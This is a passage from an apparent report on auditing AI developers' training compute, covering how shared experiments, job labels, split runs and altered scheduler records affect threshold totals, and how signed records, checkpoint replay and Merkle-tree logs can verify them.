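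The table also omits synthetic data, which Ai2 generated on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips. Even complete records from Ai2's H100 cluster would not include this work. Morrison, Smith and Strubell list its 4.87 million GPU-hours separately because the chips are not comparable. They count each chip as two GPUs, and AMD's rated peak for each half is about 192 teraFLOP per second. Measured by peak operations, the data generation was equivalent to about 0.94 million H100-hours, or 63% of the total for all the final runs.

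Ai2's tally shows that a lab can account for a project of this size by stage. It is less useful as a template for an audit because Morrison, Smith and Strubell do not explain how they decided which runs belonged to Olmo 3.

### Experiments that served several models

Some jobs belong to more than one model. The simplest case is training a base that several models share. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base took 1.12 million GPU-hours, and both the Think and Instruct versions contain its weights. Thresholds apply to each model, so the whole base counts towards both. An auditor calculating the lab's total would have to count the base only once, because adding the two models' figures would nearly double the true amount.

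Experiments are harder to assign to a model because no file connects them to it. If engineers test ten data mixtures on small models and use the best one to train two large models, the only link between the tests and the large models is the engineers' decision. The lineage search would miss all the tests, including those of the chosen mixture. An auditor would have to rely on project labels, planning documents and interviews.

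If the counting rule includes such experiments, it also has to say how much of them each model receives. Olmo 3's 6.85 million development GPU-hours served four released models, and for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version the choice matters a great deal:

| Treatment of development work | GPU-hours for 32B Instruct |
|---|---|
| Left out | 1.13 million |
| Split equally among the four models | 2.84 million |
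| Counted in full | 7.98 million |

A developer could manipulate an equal split by releasing more variants, which would lower every model's figure. Counting shared compute in full towards each model avoids that. It also fits the purpose of a capability threshold, because a lesson is as useful for the second model as for the first. But a lab's early experiments would then count towards every model it makes afterwards. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that project boundaries are blurry at institutes with earlier language-model research. Kyutai was an easier case because it built Moshi from scratch soon after its founding.

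Developers sometimes release models that they first trained as experiments. The BigScience researchers trained smaller models to settle BLOOM's design and then released several of them, so those runs were both development work for BLOOM and final training for the smaller models. An auditor should report such jobs on a separate line, with their GPU-hours and the names of the models they served, so that a regulator can apply its own rule for counting them.

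### Signed training records

All the links above depend on logs that a developer can lose or edit. It is more reliable for the system that runs each job to record hashes of the job's inputs and outputs and sign that record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) built a small platform that does this.

A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform runs the training in an isolated container, calculates a hash of every input and output, and puts the hashes in a signed record, along with details of the software and hardware. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature. They can also submit a model or dataset to see whether its hash matches the one in the record.

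Each record therefore identifies the inputs and outputs of one job. If the output hash in one record matches an input hash in another, the second job used the first job's result. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking of records into a full lineage to future work, but matching the hashes takes only a simple database query. An auditor would naturally ask where a starting model came from if its hash appears in no earlier record.

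In their tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. They report that the platform reliably detected changes to the files after training.

These tests ran on one RTX 3060, a desktop GPU, with simple TensorFlow models for classification and regression. Hashing the checkpoints of a large model would take longer, although each machine could hash its own part. The platform's ban on custom code is the more serious obstacle. Vandendriessche and colleagues ban it because a user who could run any program on the training machines might falsify the record. Frontier developers write their own training programs and change them often, so they could not work under that restriction.

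The signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. Vandendriessche and colleagues intend the platform to be a neutral third party, perhaps backed by a government agency. If the developer ran it, the developer could sign a false record. They suggest later adding specialised hardware that attests which program ran, which could reduce the dependence on the key holder. Chaining the records by hash would make later deletions detectable, as the section "Whether the records have been altered" explains.

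### Replaying parts of a run

A signed record identifies the files a job used, but an auditor may also want to check that the training described could have turned one checkpoint into the next. One way to check is to repeat some of that training. Computer scientists have studied versions of this idea, called "proof of learning", since 2021.

The developer keeps a series of checkpoints, along with the code and the exact order of the training data. The auditor picks some of the intervals between consecutive checkpoints at random, reruns the same steps from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. A close match supports the link between the two checkpoints and confirms the number of tokens in the interval, and so the number of operations.

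If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the auditor replays k of them, the chance of hitting at least one is about:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the developer of Atlas 3 saved 1,000 checkpoints during pre-training, at intervals of 50,000 GPU-hours, and misdescribed 5% of the intervals. Replaying 60 intervals would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false one, but would take 3 million GPU-hours, or 6% of the original run. With 10,000 checkpoints, the same 60 replays would take a tenth of the GPU-hours, but storing the checkpoints would become the problem. The training state needs roughly 14 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, so 10,000 checkpoints of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 57 petabytes.

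Random sampling is also likely to miss a single false interval. If one of 1,000 intervals is false, the 60 replays have a 6% chance of including it. An auditor can improve the odds by choosing intervals where the weights or the model's error changed unusually fast.

Replaying training rarely reproduces the weights exactly. Rounding makes the result of floating-point addition depend on the order of the numbers, and thousands of GPUs may not add them in the same order twice. The auditor can't compare the weights by hash, because any difference changes a hash completely, and instead has to judge how large a difference to accept. Too wide a tolerance might let a forged checkpoint pass, while too narrow a tolerance might reject a genuine one.

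A replay also needs the developer's confidential code and data, so it would probably have to run on the developer's own machines, under supervision. Like the backward search, it covers only the path that leads to the released weights and would reveal nothing about Atlas 3's abandoned branch.

### Runs split across jobs or providers

A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it across different accounts or cloud companies, so that each part looks too small to matter. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit, and proposes a way for cloud providers to detect it without seeing the customer's code or files.

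Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. The provider first compares each workload with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three or the customer declares it as training, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. They suggest setting the first threshold at about 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the parts of a divided run still exceed it. Atlas 3's pre-training would have to be split into at least 72 parts for each to stay below that lower threshold.

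The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious workloads if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is too high, an inspector looks at the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising training with fake traffic or extra computation would not help a developer much, because the developer still has to run the operations that training needs. Running the parts in sequence does not help either, because the second stage adds them together.

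The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share information about large workloads with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place. The second stage works on one customer at a time, so a developer with several shell companies would escape it unless the identity checks connected them. A company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to report it.

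The one technical failure they identify is training split into parallel parts that hardly communicate. Ordinary parallel training exchanges data about the size of the model after every step, which would be 810 GB for a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, which would reduce this to an average of 1.6 GB per step. That much traffic would still be conspicuous between two supposedly unrelated customers. Those experiments used models of at most a billion parameters on four servers with eight GPUs each, so they are weak evidence about frontier scale. Developers might also train separate expert sub-networks almost independently and join them at the end, which the method could miss.

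Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios and did not test the method on real workloads, so its false-alarm rate is unknown and could be high. They want the rate threshold low enough that a run below it would take at least three to four years to reach frontier scale. If frontier scale is 10^26 operations and the run takes three years, the threshold is the peak rate of about 1,070 H100s. Any customer who rented more than that for one workload, whatever its purpose, would be a candidate for inspection. They accept this because few companies can afford frontier training, but clusters of that size are now common.

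An auditor with access to the developer's files can test more directly for a run split in sequence, because the later part has to load the weights that the earlier part produced. If the earlier part ran at another provider, the lineage search reaches a job that started from a checkpoint that no known job wrote. Unless the developer can show where that file came from, the auditor has to treat the compute total as a lower bound.

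## Whether project and purpose labels are true

An auditor can trace many of a model's jobs through checkpoints and datasets, but some work, mainly experiments, leaves no file that leads to the model. If a job only ran an existing model, the files it read don't show whether it was testing the model or generating training data. In both cases an auditor usually starts from the project and purpose labels, which the developer's staff chose. A false label doesn't change the GPU-hours in the record, but it can keep them out of the model's total.

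### Labels with and without consequences

If a scheduler enforces its accounts, researchers can charge jobs only to accounts they belong to, and the GPU-hours come out of that account's budget. A manager who finds 400,000 unexplained GPU-hours on a team's bill will probably ask about them. Job names, comments and free-text tags don't determine which budget is charged, so nobody in finance will object if someone names a six-week training run `test2`.

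Even when an account is tightly controlled, it mainly shows which project or team a job was charged to. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017), a study of a US supercomputer, took each job's field of science from the project that the user charged. If a user with a physics allocation ran a chemistry program, the job counted as physics. An AI developer also assumes that the account matches the work if it counts every job on the evaluation team's account as evaluation.

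The pattern of wrong labels can hint at their cause. Honest mistakes, such as a mistyped project code, are usually scattered and raise a model's total about as often as they lower it. Defaults produce many wrong labels with the same value, for instance when every job submitted without an account goes to the team's usual one. Deliberate misstatements mostly lower the total, because the person making them wants a lower figure. But a default of "evaluation" also lowers every total it affects, without anyone intending it. The auditor has to correct the total whatever the cause, so the cause matters mainly for deciding how far to trust the remaining labels.

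### How labels drift

Quotas are one reason labels can be wrong. A team that has used up its GPU allowance may finish a run on another team's account. Queue priorities are another reason. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre that reserved most of its GPUs for pre-training. Evaluation jobs waited longest in the queue, although they were the smallest. A researcher who needed a quick test result would have had a reason to label an evaluation job as pre-training, which would make the training total too high.

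Researchers also reuse old job scripts. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) notes that supercomputer jobs often load software they don't need because users copy and paste scripts. These scripts also contain account and job names. If a researcher adapts last year's chatbot script to train a new model and forgets to change the account name, the scheduler logs the whole run under the chatbot project.

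Reorganisations change what a label means. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Chinese AI company SenseTime divided four of its clusters into 105 "virtual clusters", each for one group, and merged or split them when the groups did. A project that changed groups could therefore appear under two names in one year. The published job data include each day's configuration. An auditor should ask a developer for a similar dated list of teams and accounts.

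Some jobs serve two purposes under one label. A training program may stop every few thousand steps to test the model, so some evaluation happens inside jobs labelled as training. The training log shows how long the tests took, but the scheduler log doesn't separate that time from training.

### How often labels are wrong

There seems to be no sound published measurement of how often project or purpose labels are false in commercial clouds or computing centres. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage cloud spending, publishes guides that companies can use to measure their own tagging. *How to Measure Tagging Policy Compliance* calculates the share of cloud resources that have the required tags with correct values. *How to Calculate Percentage of Costs Associated with Untagged CSP Cloud Resources* calculates the share of spending that goes to untagged resources. According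 to the guide, 0% is hard to reach because some services do not accept tags. An automatic check can confirm that "evaluation" is on the approved list of values, but confirming that the job was an evaluation takes much more work.

Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, found that nobody used the standard owner and team tags in one company's production systems on Amazon's cloud. They built a system of AI agents that used work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories to identify who was responsible for 100 resources. It found 92.1% of the relevant people, weighted by how closely they worked on each resource, while a general-purpose coding agent found 54.8%. The true shares may be lower because the researchers could count only people whom at least one of the two systems had found.

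Gilat and colleagues wanted to know whom to contact about security problems, so their figures don't measure how well the method would identify a job's purpose. The evidence they used would still help an auditor. An engineer's ticket requesting GPUs for "the Atlas 3 long-context run" is good evidence of the job's purpose, especially if the engineer had no reason to think about compute thresholds.

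Supercomputing centres have measured how often they can recognise the program a job ran. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* could not match the program's name for 7.8% of machine time, and data were missing or incomplete for another 0.9%. Simakov, White and colleagues (2018), in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, could identify only about 39% of the computation by program name on a larger group of US research supercomputers between 2011 and 2017. For another 15.6%, they had a name but could not match it to a known program. These figures cover missing or unfamiliar names and would not reveal a familiar name that was false.

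### What the Acme trace shows

The Acme researchers had to infer the purpose of jobs themselves. They collected records from two clusters with 4,704 A100 GPUs between March and August 2023, and sorted the jobs by the division that submitted them and by details such as job names. They put jobs that fitted no type in an "other" category. Most auditors would probably begin the same way, but the task was easier for the researchers because they knew the organisation and their colleagues had no reason to mislead them.

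Most of the categories described a stage of development, such as pre-training or evaluation, but one covered all work on models that process images as well as text. An auditor who searched only for "pre-training" would have missed the pre-training of those models.

Pre-training jobs were a small fraction of all jobs but used most of the GPU time. The table compares the two Acme clusters with two other sets of records. In the table, "Moshi" refers to the speech model from the previous section, excluding the language model it builds on.

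| Records | Jobs selected | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime, 2020 | 8 or more GPUs | Under 10% | About 60% |
| Acme, Seren cluster, 2023 | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Acme, Kalos cluster, 2023 | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Moshi project | Runs with the most GPU time | 13% | 89% |

About 640 of the roughly 20,000 GPU jobs in Kalos used 94% of its GPU time, so an auditor could have covered that share by checking only those jobs. Evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs but 0.8% of the GPU time. Even if every evaluation label had been false, a compute total would have changed by less than the uncertainty in utilisation.

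#### Newer development

Pre-training no longer dominates compute as it once did. Reinforcement learning took more GPU-hours than pre-training for Beam, while experiments, tuning and failed runs took most of the total for Olmo 3. An auditor who checked only pre-training jobs would miss most of the compute used for either model.

It is safer to sort jobs by GPU-hours and ignore their labels at first. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on thousands of GPUs, so its jobs would be near the top of the list whatever their names. Experiments are harder to find this way because they can consist of thousands of medium-sized jobs. In the Moshi records, the last 11% of the GPU time was spread over about 3,000 runs.

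Unchecked jobs matter most when a model is close to a threshold. Atlas 3, the invented model from the previous section, used 68.75 million GPU-hours if abandoned work and evaluation do not count. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP at 70.2 million GPU-hours, so it is about 1.5 million below the threshold. Suppose the cluster logged 120 million GPU-hours in the same period and the auditor checked only the largest jobs, which made up 94% of the total. The unchecked jobs would amount to 7.2 million GPU-hours, nearly five times the margin.

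The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by drawing 60 of the unchecked jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its GPU-hours. If none were uncounted work on Atlas 3, the auditor could be 95% confident that such work made up less than 5% of the unchecked GPU-hours, or 360,000 GPU-hours. That is well within the margin, but the result holds only if the auditor correctly identifies the purpose of each sampled job.

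### Consistency tests

If a label is true, the job's other records should fit it. The Acme trace gives a rough idea of what evaluation looked like in 2023. Evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four GPUs, while pre-training jobs often used more than 100. Researchers submitted evaluation jobs in batches at low priority. In one coding test that lasted under four minutes, the GPU was idle for almost half the time, while the program loaded the model and prepared the data, and again while it checked the answers.

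The table shows four jobs that the invented developer has labelled "evaluation".

| Job | GPUs and duration | Checkpoints written | Program in the command | Later use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 for 4 minutes | None | Test suite | Table of results |
| B | 2,048 for 9 days | One every two hours | Training program | Another job started from it |
| C | 1,024 for 3 days | None | Program for running a finished model | Part of a training dataset |
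| D | 64 for 20 hours | One, since deleted | Fine-tuning program, then test suite | None |

Job A fits its label. Job B fails every test. Assuming H100s at 40% utilisation, its 442,368 GPU-hours would add about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to the total. Job C is harder to detect because it wrote no checkpoint and called no training code. Only the later use of its output shows that it generated training data.

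Job D might look like training but could be a genuine test. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a copy of a model to see whether someone could remove its safeguards, then delete the copy. The auditor could ask for the test report and check that no other job read the checkpoint.

The scheduler records size, but size alone is weak evidence of whether a label is true. Evaluations of AI agents can involve thousands of attempts at tasks that take hours, so work correctly labeled as evaluation today may be far larger than any evaluation in Acme. A large size is a reason to run the other checks on the label.

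Schedulers don't log checkpoints, so to look for them the auditor needs storage listings, backups or the program's printed output. The full training state of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, while the answers and scores from an evaluation usually need far less. The stored script or the submitted command may show which program a job called.

Project labels need similar tests. If a job on the customer-service account trains a model with the same number of parameters and layers as Atlas 3, the auditor should find out which checkpoint it started from. Companies often adapt one base model for several products, so a shared design doesn't prove that the job was part of the Atlas 3 project.

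### Identifying programs automatically

Computing centres have tried for years to identify what their users run, partly to catch cryptocurrency mining and other work outside a project's purpose. Staff still do much of this by hand. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at many participating centres find problem jobs by looking through monitoring data.

The simplest automatic way to identify what a job ran is by the name of its program file, but users can change that name at will. This method is especially poor for AI because most training code is in Python. The operating system then reports only the name of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, which is the same for training, evaluation and plotting scripts.

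Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, compared the contents of program files instead. They used "fuzzy" hashes, which are similar when the files are similar, so a classifier can recognise a new version of a known program. They tested the method on 5,333 files from 92 scientific programs, including some programs the classifier had never seen and had to mark as unknown. It scored 90% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The files came from software that a Swiss computing centre had installed for its users, so the test did not include deliberately disguised programs.

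For Python jobs, SIREN also takes a fuzzy hash of the script and lists the packages that the interpreter loaded. Jakobsche and colleagues tried it on the European supercomputer LUMI with 12 volunteers, who ran 13,448 jobs. An auditor would need such a system on every job, since people with something to hide would not volunteer. Even then, the packages would be weak evidence of a job's purpose because training and evaluation often use the same ones.

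#### Performance data

Programs also differ in how they use a machine. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) identified engineering programs with over 90% accuracy from a cloud's records of processor, disk and network activity, in a test on two machines. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used only power readings, and most of its identifications reached precision and recall as high as 90% when a single program ran on the rack. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguished AI training from other GPU work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% in the hardest disguised cases.

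Even an accurate classifier can produce a poor list of suspect jobs because training jobs are so rare. Acme's Seren cluster had 664,000 GPU jobs, of which about 6,000 were pre-training. A classifier that mislabeled 2% of them would make about 13,000 mistakes, more than twice the number of pre-training jobs. An auditor should therefore apply the classifier only to the largest few hundred jobs and examine every case where it disagrees with the job's label.

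The auditor also needs performance data matched to particular jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) did this on an academic cluster by combining per-second readings with Slurm's records of which job held which GPU. Users could opt out of the collection, which would leave a gap in an audit. Some clusters already store a performance summary in the job record. On the Slurm cluster in *OmniPilot* (2026), about 92% of jobs had one in the administrators' comment field. An auditor there could compare labels with GPU activity without asking for separate monitoring data, though administrators can edit that field.

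None of these methods identifies which project a job belongs to, because the same training program may use identical power whether the job produces a released model or a discarded experiment.

#### Reading code and logs

A job's code is more informative, and language models can now read it. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, a system that helps a scheduler predict how long jobs will take. A language model looks through the job's files, opens the ones that seem relevant, and extracts the name and type of the job's model, the task, the dataset and the number of training steps. SchedMate then finds earlier jobs with similar details and averages their durations.

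Estimates of job duration based on code were off by less than the job's true duration for 85.7% of jobs. An existing estimator that relied on details such as the user and job name did so for only 27.7%. This suggests that code is a much better guide to a job than its name. But the test used 500 training jobs that all shared one codebase, which made similar jobs easier to find.

A second part of SchedMate extracts training progress from logs. It succeeded on 84.3% of 1,000 artificial logs, half of them padded with irrelevant text, compared with 59.2% for a language model without SchedMate's filter. Wang and colleagues measured how well the system supports scheduling, so neither figure shows how accurately it would identify a job's purpose. An auditor would have to measure that accuracy on jobs whose purpose is already certain before using the system this way.

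The code analysis took less than 10 seconds per job on one GPU, so analyzing a cluster's 10,000 largest jobs would take little more than a day. The main model had only 7 billion parameters and was openly available, so a developer could run the analysis on its own machines without sending confidential code to the auditor. The code may be harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues say that Microsoft, SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had the complete code and logs of every job, but Slurm keeps job scripts only if an operator enables this.

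### Jobs whose purpose changes later

A label can be true when a researcher submits the job and misleading by the time of the audit. Suppose a developer runs ten experiments in March to compare mixtures of training data, all labelled "experiment". Each uses 400,000 GPU-hours, or about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. In June the team decides the seventh model is good enough to keep and continues training it as the base of Atlas 4.

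Under the European Commission's rules, the seventh run counts from then on, while the other nine, like other abandoned runs, probably do not. An auditor who relied on the label alone would reach a total of zero under these rules. Casper and colleagues would count all ten runs, for a total of 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The auditor can find the seventh run because a later job loaded its checkpoint. The developer should keep the original label, which is evidence of what the team intended in March, and add a dated entry that names Atlas 4 and the job that first used the checkpoint. Earlier audits of other models would remain valid, but the auditor of Atlas 4 could not reuse their list of experiments to exclude.

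Evaluations can change purpose in a similar way. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers programming problems in a test. It generates 50 million answers with an average length of 2,600 tokens, and a program checks which ones work. Two months later, engineers select 2 million of the correct answers to train the next model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the test took:

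2 × 100 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^6 × 2,600 = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The Commission's rules excluded all of this compute while the work was only a test. Once the developer used some of the answers as private training data, the work was no longer purely diagnostic. If the Commission's rule on rejected synthetic samples applies, all of the compute counts towards the next model. The developer could argue that it generated the other 48 million answers only for the test. Counting only the answers it used would give 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the total. The Commission's example does not clearly settle this case, because it concerns samples that a developer generates in order to select from them.

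The test's own records would not show the change, so the auditor has to trace the answers in the next model's training data back to the job that produced them. If engineers copied the answers into a new file without noting their source, the auditor could search the training data for a sample of the test's answers.

### Deliberate relabelling

An auditor can check job labels for later changes, just as financial auditors routinely examine expenses that managers have moved between categories. The first step is to compare the current label with any copy from the time of submission, such as one in the submitted command or the log of requests to Kubernetes. Changes made after a job has ended deserve an explanation, particularly if many of them came shortly before the developer calculated a compute total. A reorganisation can also produce a burst of changes, but it should affect small and large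 jobs alike and come with a dated announcement.

If the label was false from the start, the auditor won't find a change to it and has to rely on the consistency tests. Large jobs are hard to misdescribe consistently because they leave many traces. A run on thousands of GPUs for several weeks normally involves budget requests, tickets about failures, messages between engineers and a series of checkpoints. The people who worked on it also know what it was for, so the auditor should interview several of them separately. Small jobs leave fewer traces, but a developer would need a great many of them to hide a significant amount of compute.

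If the developer still cannot show what some jobs were for, the auditor can calculate the total with and without them. For example, if Atlas 3's total is 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP without 1 million unexplained GPU-hours of "evaluation", including them raises it to 9.9 × 10^25, and the model is below the 10^26 threshold either way. If 3 million GPU-hours are unexplained, the total with them is 1.02 × 10^26, and the auditor cannot confirm that the model stayed below the threshold.

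## Whether the records have been altered

An audit can take place a year or more after a job ended. In the meantime, the developer's own administrators control the job records, so an auditor needs a way to check whether the records still contain what the scheduler wrote.

A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can change or delete, and a tamper-evident record is one that people can change, but not without an auditor being able to tell. Neither property ensures that the record was accurate when it was written. If a developer modified its scheduler to log 512 GPUs whenever a job used 4,096, even a tamper-proof log would preserve the wrong number.

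Software alone can make tampering with records detectable, but preventing it requires special hardware. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a log entry, and that prevention takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe newer equivalents, such as external devices with storage that nobody can rewrite, but consider them impractical for ordinary and cloud machines.

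### Databases, backups and log servers

An ordinary accounting database gives an auditor little protection against altered records. Slurm lets people edit some fields of finished jobs, and anyone with the database password can change the rest. The people with that password work for the company under audit, and an edited row looks the same as an original one.

MySQL and MariaDB, which store Slurm's records, can keep a "binary log" of every change. If someone cut the GPU count of the last atlas2_main run in the Slurm example from 4,096 to 512, the log would contain that change and its time. But by default, MariaDB leaves the log off and MySQL deletes log files after 30 days. An administrator with enough privileges can also switch the log off for one session, make the edit and switch it back on.

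Backups are better evidence. The run ended on 4 March, so its GPU count, nodes and times should be the same in that night's backup as in today's database. An auditor can compare every finished job this way and ask about any differences. The comparison fails if the operator overwrites backups after a few weeks, or if the administrators who can edit the database can also edit the backups. A copy is much harder to change if it is held by an outside storage company that refuses deletions for a fixed period.

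Operators can also send each record to a separate log server as soon as the scheduler writes it. Schneier and Kelsey consider the problem solved if a machine has a constant, reliable and fast connection to a trusted one. Clusters have good connections and job records are small, so this is easy to arrange. If the security department runs the log server, one dishonest cluster administrator can't alter both copies. But the security department and the cluster administrators work for the same company, so a separate server is weak protection if senior managers want the records altered.

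Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) note in *SealFS* that someone with full control of a machine can alter even signed log files, so signing the logs on the cluster doesn't rule out tampering.

### A hash chain and an outside witness

An operator could store a cryptographic hash next to each job record, but an administrator who edited the record could recalculate its hash too. A hash chain links the records by including the previous result in each calculation:

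C(i) = H(C(i − 1), X(i))

A hash chain computes a digest for each job record from that record and the previous digest. If someone changes record 3 in a log of a million, the third digest and every later one change. Deleting, inserting or reordering records also breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small logging library that uses such a chain. In 2,000 trials with random changes of these four kinds, its check detected every one, as the construction guarantees.

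The chain's weakness is that whoever holds the records can recalculate all of it. After editing record 3, an administrator can recompute the later digests, and the new chain will pass every check. At the speeds Nakrani measured, this would take less than a minute for a million records. Nakrani acknowledges the problem and says the latest digest has to be anchored outside the system.

The developer therefore has to lodge the digest with an outsider, such as a regulator, an audit firm or a timestamping service. If it does so on 1 April, an auditor in October can recompute the chain up to 1 April and compare the result with the outsider's copy. To hide an edit, the developer would have to find different records that produce the same digest, which is infeasible with a modern hash function. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 32 bytes long. It reveals nothing useful about the jobs, so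 sharing it exposes no trade secrets.

A developer can do a crude version of this without new software by exporting each month's job records, hashing the file and sending the hash to the regulator. The regulator could detect later edits to that month's records, as long as the developer kept the file. An auditor can also ask for such a hash at the start of an audit, so that nobody can change the records during the audit without being detected.

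### Proofs from a tree of eight records

To prove that a single record belongs to a hash chain, the developer has to supply data for every record between it and the lodged digest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that this could take 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design, which uses a Merkle tree to combine hashes in pairs, needed about 3 KB.

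The example log below has eight job records. The first three are the runs of atlas2_main.

| Record | Job | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | atlas2_main, run 1 | 122,880 |
| 2 | atlas2_main, run 2 | 49,152 |
| 3 | atlas2_main, run 3 | 24,576 |
| 4 | Evaluation | 16 |
| 5 | Data cleaning | 640 |
| 6 | Debugging | 8 |
| 7 | Fine-tuning | 900 |
| 8 | Evaluation | 64 |

In the tree, h3 is the hash of record 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root, R8. The developer deposits only the root.

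```
                  R8
             /          \
        h1234            h5678
        /   \            /   \
     h12     h34      h56     h78
     / \     / \      / \     / \
   h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6 h7   h8
```

#### Inclusion

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the developer supplies the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

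1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the lodged root.

If someone had changed 4,096 GPUs to 512 after the developer lodged the root, h3 would be different and the last step would fail. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof.

The auditor sees none of the other seven records. But hashes don't hide a record that is easy to guess, because an outsider can hash each guess and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to every record before hashing it.

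#### Consistency

A consistency proof shows that records have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. Suppose the developer lodged a root, R6, when the log had six records, and lodges another, R8, a day later when it has eight. The developer could have rewritten record 3 in between. To show that it didn't, it supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider combines h1234 with h56, which should give R6. Then the outsider combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678, which should give R8. Both results can match only if the first six records are the same in both trees.

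The outsider can therefore act as a witness without seeing any jobs. It keeps the latest root and accepts a new one only if it comes with a consistency proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that someone has to do this checking. If a developer knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the records behind it.

#### Searching for large jobs

Crosby and Wallach also let each node of the tree carry a summary of the records below it, and the hashes protect that summary. For job records, the summary could be the largest number of GPU-hours used by any one job. An auditor could then ask for every job above 10,000 GPU-hours. The developer would hand over records 1 to 3, the hash h4 with its maximum of 16, and the hash h5678 with its maximum of 900. The auditor would know that the other five records were all below the limit without reading them.

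This would suit an audit, since a small share of jobs accounts for most of the GPU time. But a dishonest developer could attach too small a number to a record when adding it, so the auditor should open a random sample of the withheld records and check their numbers.

The same summaries can make deletion safer. A developer might agree with a regulator to delete the records of jobs below one GPU-hour after two years. It would keep the hashes and summaries of the deleted records and could use them to prove that it had removed no records of larger jobs.

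### Keys that change after every entry

A witness protects only the records that a lodged root covers. Forward-secure logging gives newer records some protection. Its aim, which the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined, is to stop someone who takes over a machine today from secretly changing the entries it wrote yesterday.

In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the logging machine and a trusted outsider begin with the same secret key. For each entry, the machine does three things:

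1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new digest. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work out the key for entry 500 or forge that entry. The outsider still has the first key, so they can calculate all the later ones and check every code.

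The intruder can still delete entries. Cutting off the end of a log is the hardest deletion to notice, because the remaining entries all have valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey rely on the machine's next contact with the outsider to reveal the gap. Zhao and colleagues' system, Nitro, keeps a running code for all earlier entries in memory and encrypts the copies it saves to disk, so an intruder can't restore an old code to match a shortened log.

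Forward-secure logging protects a developer from hackers better than it protects an auditor from the developer. A hacker gets in after logging has begun, but a dishonest developer controls the machine from the start and can copy the first key before the machine erases it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey wrote that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. They can still help if a company decides to change its records only after they are written, because it cannot do so undetected unless someone kept the early keys.

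### Certificate Transparency

Merkle-tree logs already work on a much larger scale than any cluster would need. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and an attacker with a wrongly issued one can impersonate a site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of these certificates, using essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach, with inclusion and consistency proofs like the ones above. According to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, many of these logs hold more than two billion certificates, and one log of a newer, simpler design costs about $10,000 a year to run.

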